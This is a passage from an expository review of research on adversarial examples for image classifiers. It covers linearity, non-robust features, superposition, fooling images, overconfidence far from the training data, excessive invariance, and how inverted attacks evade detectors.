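Several observations fit this account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the direction of the fast gradient sign method, the ten logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong labels occur only in tiny pockets. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks, which should cancel errors specific to any one of them, barely helped, and the group still misclassified 91.1% of the images made to fool it.

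The linear account would also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a maxout network and tested them on two simpler classifiers, softmax regression and an RBF network, which responds only near stored points. When the maxout network and softmax regression were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%.

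Two classifiers that picked at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so even the RBF network's agreement is well above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that this network also behaves partly linearly. The agreement could also mean that any classifier tends to make certain mistakes, such as confusing a 4 with a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of the mistakes that transfer between models.

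The RBF network differs more clearly in its confidence. It mislabelled 55.4% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

### What linearity leaves out

Later results show that networks are close to linear only over short distances. DeepFool's linear steps quickly reach the nearest boundary. But in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, a single gradient step rarely produced a chosen wrong label, while many small steps almost always did. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers haven't proved more robust.

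High dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier fragile. Suppose the images in class A are all a uniform dark grey of 0.25 and those in class B a uniform light grey of 0.75. A linear classifier can separate them by average brightness, with the boundary at 0.5. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change the pixels by 0.25 on average, whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million, because extra pixels increase the margin as fast as they increase the effect of the attack.

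A linear classifier is fragile only if it gives large weights to directions in which the classes are close together. The linear explanation describes how an attacker exploits such weights, but not why training produces them.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks learn these weights because they improve accuracy. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

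average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

A network can be more accurate when it relies more on a fragile feature than on a sturdy one. Suppose a classifier measures two features of a photograph, shape and texture. The shape score averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The texture score averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.02. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, the most accurate linear classifier weights each score by its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for shape and 250 for texture.

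This classifier is almost never wrong, but a typical dog, with scores of 1 and 0.1, is only about 0.10 from the boundary. A classifier that used only shape would put the same dog at a distance of 1, but it would mislabel 16% of ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of problem with two bell-shaped classes and show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the L2 norm that limits the attacker.

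Their main experiment tests whether real perturbations contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class t and search for a small perturbation that makes the network label the photograph t.
3. Give the altered photograph the label t, so that to a person it looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered photographs and their new labels.
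5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per value. The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
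|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target is always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset. The bottom row is the most convincing. There, every altered cat in the CIFAR-10 training set is labelled "deer", because deer is the next class in the list. A network that learned what cats look like from these photographs would wrongly label the unaltered test cats "deer". A network can reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

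The result with random targets is slightly harder to interpret, because a perturbation can add faint traces of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that these traces can account for a small part of the accuracy. In the next-class version, the visible features can only lower the accuracy.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They used a network trained on perturbed images (adversarial training). For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same values in the network's second-to-last layer. The adjusted image then contained mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the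 original photographs gave only 4.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training on them gave 82.5%. When the adjusted images were made with an ordinary network instead, robust accuracy was 0.8%. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the training data.

Shared features would also explain why an image made to fool one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled photographs. The architectures that learned most from these photographs were also the easiest to fool with images made against the original ResNet-50.

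Not every perturbation contains useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn and Lee (2022) argue that the important patterns are ones people can recognise. A single perturbation, they say, contains a recognisable but incomplete picture obscured by noise. To recover the picture, they added Gaussian noise to many copies of a photograph, computed a perturbation for each copy on several networks, and averaged the perturbations. Many of the averages looked like a negative of the object in the photograph, so adding the perturbation partly cancels the object.

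They then reversed the sign of these averages and showed them to other networks without the photograph. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations from the many-step gradient sign method, the networks named the original object 63% of the time for averages and 9% of the time for single perturbations. The averages were also stronger attacks. The networks labelled 94% of the photographs correctly, and 82% after random changes of 0.03 per value. Accuracy fell to 39% with single perturbations of that size and 21% with averaged ones.

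The random changes are a matched noise control, so the shape of the perturbation clearly matters. But the 63% figure came from networks, not people. Averaging across networks also keeps what their perturbations have in common, which may not be what fools any particular network. The result therefore doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which shows that perturbations contain useful patterns whether or not a person could learn to see them.

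### More features than dimensions

Some researchers have recently looked for the cause in how networks store features. In what is called superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions aren't all at right angles. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. The drawback is interference, where activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others.

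Suppose a network has to pass its evidence for four classes through two numbers. One number stores the evidence for ship minus the evidence for frog, and the other stores the evidence for cat minus the evidence for truck. Each class's score is then the evidence for that class minus the evidence for the other class in its pair. This works as long as images rarely contain evidence for both classes in a pair.

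Suppose an image has evidence of 1 for ship, 0.8 for cat and none for the other classes, so the network labels it "ship". If an attacker adds 0.3 of evidence for frog, the ship score falls to 0.7 and the label becomes "cat". The image still contains more evidence for ship than for anything else, and the attacker added no evidence for cat. If the network had a separate number for each of the four classes, the same change would not have affected the label.

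Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks trained on an artificial task of this type. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A narrow middle layer forces the network to use superposition. The researchers could recompute the correct label after any change, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's label without changing the correct one.

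For a linear network, they derive the most effective L2 perturbation from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input into the middle layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to compute the two class scores. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero.

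This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and projected gradient descent also follows a gradient, so the two should agree with or without superposition. The transfer result is more informative, because the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more similar across separately trained networks.

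Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores in most of these experiments, but also studied a version without one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature is active less often, the network packs more features into the same space. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs like those in the four-class example. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without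 it had about twice as much interference between features. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they could test only whether making such a network more robust reduces its superposition. They took ImageNet ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction errors were smaller for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Images from projected gradient descent also activated more features than unaltered photographs did, averaging 351 against 126 in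 the last group of layers. Images from the fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

The autoencoder result fits the theory of non-robust features just as well. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, it has fewer features to store and the autoencoder's task becomes easier. The two accounts may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because perturbations activate combinations of features that are themselves useful. They haven't tested this idea, and they conclude only that superposition is at least one cause, which is a more modest claim than the one in their title.

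### Regions with almost nothing in them

Non-robust features and superposition explain how a small change to a photograph can alter its label. A fooling image doesn't start from a photograph, so explaining it requires an account of how the classifier labels inputs that don't resemble photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that the classifier is a discriminative model. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of encountering the image at all. Training places boundaries between the classes but doesn't limit how far a class extends away from the others. The region for a class may therefore be much larger than the part its training examples occupy, and an image deep inside the region can receive high confidence without resembling any of those examples.

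There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. An MNIST classifier is trained on 60,000 of these images and then assigns one of ten digits to any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues call this their leading hypothesis and don't measure the regions. Their indirect evidence is that separate runs evolved different patterns for the same class, as we would expect if the region for that class is large. An evolved image also needs only features that distinguish its class from the others, not everything that a real member of the class would have.

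Nguyen et al. tested whether repetition helps their CPPN images fool the network, since the repeated patterns in many of them could be a side effect of the encoding. When they removed some of the copies by hand, confidence fell in many of the images, though only slightly, so the extra copies had raised the network's confidence. They infer that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned that a remote control has a limited number of buttons should become less confident when an image shows too many.

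This supports the inference, but the evidence is limited because Nguyen and colleagues show selected examples and don't report the average drop in confidence. Repetition also isn't necessary for high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the elaborate patterns came from the search method and that simpler images would work equally well. The nearly black images that SPOOF later produced support their argument.

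Networks can also be confident about meaningless parts of real photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) looks for a set of pixels that is enough for a confident label without information about the rest of the image. The paper defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person. In its example, a classifier that detects cancer in medical images has learned to recognise rulers if the pixels that show a ruler are enough for a confident diagnosis.

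The researchers applied this method to popular convolutional networks and found that small, uninformative sets of pixels could be sufficient. Combining several networks, or hiding random parts of the input during training, made these sets more meaningful but only partly solved the problem.

Overinterpretation suggests that an unrecognisable image could receive high confidence because it contains patterns that reliably predict the class in real photographs. A ruler, for example, may predict the diagnosis in the training data, just as non-robust features predict the class. Fooling images therefore may not always exploit a part of the input space that training left unconstrained.

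### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a precise version of the claim that scores keep growing. Their theorem covers networks built from ordinary layers with ReLU units. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant:

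fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The inputs αx form a ray that starts at the origin, which is the black image, and passes through x. The proof follows this ray:

1. Each region is convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region after leaving it. There are finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in the same one.
2. In that region, the logit for class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The gap between two logits therefore grows in proportion to α, and the constants matter less and less.
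3. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls away from all the others, and softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every x, provided no two classes have identical weights vₖ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition.

For example, with two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the leading class a confidence of 88%. If we ignore the constants and multiply the input by five, the logits become 10 and 0, and the confidence rises to 99.995%, even though the larger input contains no new information about the class.

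The problem remains if we divide all the logits by a fixed number before softmax, a common way to make a network less confident. If we divide them by ten, an input ten times as large restores the old confidence. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), avoids the problem by adding an extra class to the network and proves that, far from the data, this class's probability dominates those of the original classes.

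Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove that fooling images exist. As they point out, it needs an unbounded space and doesn't directly apply to images. Pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1, so an image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25.

They therefore tested the effect on images of uniform random noise. They generated the images and found how much each had to be scaled up before the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Then they clipped the scaled values back to the valid range and measured the confidence again. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

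| Training data | Median scaling factor | Clipped images with over 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images were valid, and almost all of them fooled the networks. But multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values above 1, so clipping turns the CIFAR-10 images almost white, with scattered darker and coloured specks. These images are probably all very similar, and the 99.9% may mostly reflect the network giving one confident label to nearly white images.

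A directed search inside the valid range shows the same thing with more varied images. On smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 82.5%. When Hein and colleagues changed each value by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, the average rose to 100%.

The theorem also can't be the general explanation for fooling images, because it doesn't cover the vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues easily fooled with static. That network uses attention, which multiplies together values computed from the image, so its logits aren't linear within regions. The hypothesis of oversized regions doesn't depend on ReLU units, so it could still apply.

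### Would a model of p(x) notice?

Nguyen and colleagues expected a generative model to be harder to fool because it also estimates p(x). A fooling image should have a very low p(x), and the system could then lower its confidence in the label. They couldn't test this because the generative models of 2014 didn't work well on data as large as ImageNet.

Later generative models could estimate p(x) for colour photographs, but the results were discouraging. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN, which they had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper concludes that likelihood alone can't identify inputs like the training data, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than the content of a picture. It also shows that, for one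 simplified type of model, the problem would remain whatever weights training produced.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the problem is worst when the unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images are simpler than the training images. Many fooling images are simple too. A SPOOF image is almost entirely black, so a generative model may well give it a high likelihood. The static from direct encoding, however, has no regular structure, and a low p(x) might be enough to expose it.

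In high dimensions, it is normal for a model to give its highest likelihoods to images it would almost never produce. For a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical sample. But nearly all random samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. Statisticians call this region the typical set.

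Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose this as the cause of the failures. Their test compares an input's likelihood with those of the training data, so too high a likelihood counts against the input as much as too low a one. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar image with a normal likelihood would still pass.

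These results concern whole datasets of ordinary pictures rather than images optimised to fool a classifier. They show that an unfamiliar image doesn't always have a low p(x), but not how often a good generative model would catch a fooling image. A generative model also failed to resist small perturbations in one early test, where Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to raise its error rate on MNIST digits from 0.88% to 97.5%.

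## Are they one weakness or two?

A gradient search can make both kinds of image, and some explanations, such as excessive linearity, cover both, but these similarities don't show that the two kinds expose the same weakness. If the weakness were the same, a network that resisted one kind should also resist the other, and the relevant experiments have given mixed results.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

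A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its label when the object hasn't changed, or too invariant, keeping its label when the object has changed or disappeared. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that deep networks have both faults and that research on small perturbations has focused almost entirely on sensitivity.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives precise definitions. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and O(x) the label people would give it, with O(x) = ⊥ if people can't label it at all. Suppose the network labels x correctly, and let x* be an altered version of x within a distance ε of it.

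- x* exposes excessive sensitivity if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that such a small change leaves O(x) as it was.
- x* exposes excessive invariance if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), provided that O(x*) is not ⊥.

If someone alters a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the network still labels it "3", the network is excessively invariant. This definition doesn't cover a 3 altered until it looks like static, because people can't label static. Fooling images therefore fit neither definition, though they fit invariance in a looser sense, where the network keeps a label after the object is no longer recognisable.

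The same image can count as either fault. Suppose people see a cat but the network labels it "dog". An attacker could have started from a photograph of a cat and changed only the network's label, or started from a photograph of a dog and changed the object without changing the label. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that only the reference image differs. But the cat photograph may be very close to the altered image and the dog photograph far from it. In that case, a defence that keeps the label constant near every photograph would correct the label of this image, but it would not help with a fooling image that has no photograph nearby.

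### Identical logits for different pictures

An ordinary network discards information at every layer, which makes it hard to see which information its logits don't depend on. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network in which every step is reversible, so it outputs as many numbers as the image contains. If the network sorted 784-pixel images of digits into ten classes, ten of these numbers would serve as logits, and the classification would not depend on the other 774.

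The attack combines the logits of image A with the ignored numbers of image B and runs the network backwards. In a two-pixel example, let the score be x₁ + x₂ and the ignored number x₁ − x₂. Image A is (0.9, 0.1), with a score of 1.0, and image B is (0.2, 0.6), with an ignored number of −0.4. The only image with a score of 1.0 and an ignored number of −0.4 is (0.3, 0.7). It is dark on the left and bright on the right, like B, but has the same score as A.

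The same thing happened on ImageNet. The combined images looked like B and had all 1,000 logits of A. The network was about as accurate as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues also used a gradient search on an ordinary ResNet-152 to find images of other objects that had nearly the same logits.

Any function that reduces 784 numbers to ten must give many images the same output, so shared logits are a fault only when the images show different objects. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence for it. When they trained a second classifier on only the numbers the first one ignored, it was more accurate than the first.

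Their remedy is to train the network so that this second classifier fails, which forces the evidence for the class into the logits. They tested it on MNIST digits with one extra pixel whose position gave away the class. During training, a network could classify the images from this pixel alone, but the pixel was missing from the test images. A ResNet got 73.8% of the test digits wrong, the reversible network 57.1%, and the reversible network with the new loss 34.7%. The new loss therefore reduced the reversible network's error by 22 points. Jacobsen and colleagues credit the loss with an improvement of up to 38 points, measured against the ResNet, which has a different architecture.

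### Training with too large a budget

Tramèr and colleagues show that training against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose that, for a certain image of a 3, the nearest image people would call a 5 is at an L∞ distance of 0.35. A network trained to keep its label under every change up to 0.4 has to label that 5 as "3". With a smaller limit, the network may still mislabel images farther from the original that people see as a 3.

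A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. The measure would have to place every image closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. A program could then label every new image correctly by storing one example per class and finding the nearest one.

To test the effect on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues altered digits so that people would read them as different ones. For each original, their program searched the training set for a digit of another class that closely matched it after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then made the original look more like that digit, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of the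 digits and the researcher on 88%. These success rates aren't surprising, because an attacker with this budget can reduce the contrast between ink and paper from 1 to 0.2.

The table shows how often networks agreed with people on the digits whose class had changed. All three networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Network | About 25 pixels changed | L∞ budget 0.3 | L∞ budget 0.4 |
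|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The middle column is based on few images because the program succeeded on only 21% of digits at that budget. The undefended network also did badly there, so training against perturbations worsened an existing weakness.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network kept the original label for 96%. But people saw a different digit in many of them, and the network's label matched theirs on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered digits, it matched theirs on 12%, about what guessing would give. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong when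 the change has turned the digit into a different one.

Networks trained with budgets below 0.1, too small to turn one digit into another, were also more vulnerable than the undefended network, so excessive budgets don't fully explain the vulnerability. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for norm-bounded robustness increases this vulnerability.

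Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the test set contains hardly any awkward cases. A network can rely on features that survive large changes but don't define the class. Tramèr and colleagues' example is the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4. Such features are the opposite of the non-robust ones that Ilyas and colleagues described. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

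All these measurements come from MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks of the time could resist large changes. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues give an example rather than measurements. They replaced a goldfinch in an image with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm left the bird easy to recognise. A network that resisted all changes of this size would have to give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image.

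### The inverted attack

None of this work removes the object altogether. Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, proposed an attack that does, by reversing both conditions of an ordinary norm-bounded attack:

find x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ > ε_l and f(x′) = y

The label y is the correct one, and ε_l is now a minimum distance instead of a maximum. The attacker follows the gradient sign method with a minus sign, so that each step lowers the loss for the correct label:

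x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The three-pixel classifier from the beginning labelled (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) as A with 65% confidence. A step of 0.5 in the direction that favours A gives (0.7, 0, 1) after clipping and raises the confidence to 91%. Further steps lead to (1, 0, 1), which was the best fooling image for A. The inverted attack is therefore a search for a fooling image that starts from a photograph of the target class. Borji presents it as a faster way than evolution to make fooling images, and as a way to bring both kinds of adversarial image into one framework.

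On MNIST, a single step of 0.9 left 75% of the labels unchanged, and five steps left more than 99% unchanged. Borji wrote that people would score 0% on such images but didn't test anyone.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to four ImageNet networks and added versions with momentum, which average the gradient over several steps. The tests used 1,000 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly. With a nominal size of 80 brightness steps and 250 iterations, between 43.5% and 94.4% of the images kept their label, depending on the network and the version. Tuning the momentum raised the share to 99% on Inception v3. Failed attacks produced labels such as "spider web" for a dog.

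Nie and colleagues concede that their usual settings don't guarantee the minimum distance. The images still changed a lot, though. If they used the standard formula, the signal-to-noise ratios they report correspond to a typical change of more than 100 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. They didn't test the images on people either.

### Can people still recognise the images?

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), which has the same main title as the earlier paper, tries to measure what both previous papers assumed. After each gradient step, the program checks the image's L2 distance from the photograph and pushes it back out if it has come too close. At equal distances on CIFAR-10, all the attack versions that Nie and colleagues had compared succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, so much of the earlier difference between them probably came from how far they moved the image.

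For each attacked image, Borji also made a control with Gaussian noise of matched size. He clipped the pixel values to the valid range after scaling the noise, so the noise in the control is slightly smaller than intended. Five volunteers and two other networks, a VGG-11 trained on ordinary photographs and a network trained only on outlines, judged whether the object was still recognisable. The volunteers could answer "cannot tell".

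The table gives the share of correct answers for CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 continued to label correctly with almost 100% confidence:

| Minimum L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attacked image | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, matched noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| VGG-11, attacked image | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| VGG-11, matched noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
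| Outline network, attacked image | 60% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 10.5% |

At a distance of 16, a typical pixel value has changed by about 74 out of 255. The volunteers answered "cannot tell" for 83% of the attacked images at that distance, while the ResNet-18 kept every label. Its perfect score was guaranteed because Borji studied only images that had kept their label, but almost every attack had succeeded, so this excluded few images. The sample is tiny, with 260 judgements in total and only 12 for the attacked images at the largest distance. But the drop from 88% to 8% is too large to be chance, so people fail on images that the network still labels correctly.

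Borji also claims that this gap comes from the structure of the perturbation and not just from the loss of visible detail. The evidence for this is weaker. Noise harmed VGG-11 far more than the attack did, but the volunteers did about equally badly on both. VGG-11 is also a poor model of human vision. It recognised almost half of the attacked images at a distance of 16, where the volunteers recognised 8%, but only 54% of the noisy images at a distance of 2.5, where they recognised 81%. It seems to detect traces of the attack that people can't see, and to cope worse with plain noise. The simplest reading of the pilot is that people fail because the change is large, while the ResNet-18 succeeds because the change points in a direction that supports its label.

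On MNIST, the substitute network still recognised 94% of the attacked digits at the largest distance, so those images may not be unrecognisable.

Borji repeated the test on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with CLIP as the judge. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8, CLIP recognised 66% of the attacked images and 17% of the noisy ones. On ImageNet at a distance of 100, it recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. CLIP's result for attacked CIFAR-10 images is well above the volunteers' 37%. CLIP is not a reliable judge of what people can see, since Gupta and colleagues fooled an encoder of this type with a few hundred coloured specks.

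The attack also seems to destroy texture before outlines. By a distance of 5, a measure of texture similarity between the original and the attacked image had dropped to zero, while a measure of shared edges was still 0.45. Borji expected a vision transformer to benefit from the surviving edges, because these networks rely more on shape, but the transformer recognised fewer of the images than a second convolutional network did. He doesn't report the same measures for matched noise, so any large change might destroy texture first.

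### What the detectors detect

A designer might let the classifier keep its label and try to reject the image instead. Borji set several detectors to each reject 5% of ordinary photographs.

Two of the detection methods use only the logits. One rejects images that the network classifies with low confidence, and the other computes an energy score from all the logits. Neither flagged any of the attacked images, which was almost inevitable because the attack lowers the loss for the correct label and so raises the confidence. The network also appeared perfectly calibrated (its confidence matched its accuracy), but only because Borji counted the original label as correct even when the object had gone.

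The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's values in the network's second-to-last layer are from those of the training images, relative to their usual spread. If a value normally varies by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations. This detector flagged 100% of the attacked images at every distance from 1 upwards.

At a distance of 1, however, the volunteers still recognised 88% of the attacked images, slightly more than the 85% for unaltered ones. The detector also flagged 98% of images with ordinary small perturbations, which people recognise easily, but only 70% of house-number photographs from a different dataset. It therefore detects unusual internal values, not unrecognisable images, and rejecting everything it flagged would discard many pictures that people could easily label. The result also depends on the network, since on a vision transformer the same detector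 flagged 1% of the attacked images at a distance of 1 and 50% at 16.

Borji then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. The adaptive attack minimises

J(x′, y) + λ · d(x′)

where d is the Mahalanobis distance and λ sets how much it counts. The images stayed at an L2 distance of about 12 from the originals.

| λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that kept their label | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 11% |
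| Flagged by the Mahalanobis detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged for low confidence | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% | 1% |

Even a very small λ made the detector useless without reducing the attack's success. The attack also evaded a second detector fitted to different photographs, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's exact parameters. Versions of the detector that used another layer or a separate spread for each class also failed once the attacker included two layers in the objective. One version had seemed to survive only because Borji had first set its threshold on the same photographs he used to fit it. It rejected 77% of new, ordinary photographs.

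### Are the weaknesses unrelated?

Borji concludes that resistance to small perturbations and resistance to the inverted attack are "orthogonal". He attacked a ResNet-18 with several defences and compared each version's robust accuracy against ordinary small perturbations with its resistance to the inverted attack. The main results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Robust accuracy, small perturbations | Inverted attack succeeds, largest distance |
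|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 11% | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 45% | 100% |

The adversarially trained network is the most informative case. Training had given it real protection against small perturbations, but the inverted attack still worked every time, so protection against one attack isn't enough to protect against the other.

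Borji reports a correlation of −0.02 between robust accuracy and resistance averaged over all distances, but this doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because resistance hardly varies. In the four rows above, only one network resisted at all, and only 1% of the time. The correlation for these rows is −0.09, but it would be 0.97 if that 1% belonged to the adversarially trained network instead of the JPEG one. On MNIST, robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 86%, but every network failed completely, so no correlation could be calculated. Borji calls this "the strongest possible statement of orthogonality". But when every network fails every time, the test can't show whether some came closer to resisting than others.

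Adversarial training was also not designed to stop this attack. It trains a network to keep the correct label within a small distance of a photograph and sets no requirement for images much farther away. When the object disappears and only static remains, none of a classifier's ten labels is correct, so switching from "cat" to "truck" would be no more accurate. A better test would allow the network to reject the image or report low confidence.

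Borji also doesn't report whether people, or even his substitute networks, could recognise the images made against the adversarially trained network. This could matter a great deal, because those images might contain more of the object than images made against an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues mention a finding that supports this possibility. Engstrom and colleagues found that, in adversarially trained networks, it is hard to find two images that people label differently but that have nearly the same logits. Jacobsen and colleagues had found that such pairs are common in undefended networks.

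The two weaknesses are therefore distinct but probably related, and the relation seems to depend on the kind of invariance. Training against small perturbations made MNIST networks worse at detecting when one digit had become another, but according to Engstrom and colleagues, it made logits better at separating pictures of different objects. None of these studies measured whether it changes how much of an object must remain before an inverted attack can succeed.

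### Do the images work on other networks?

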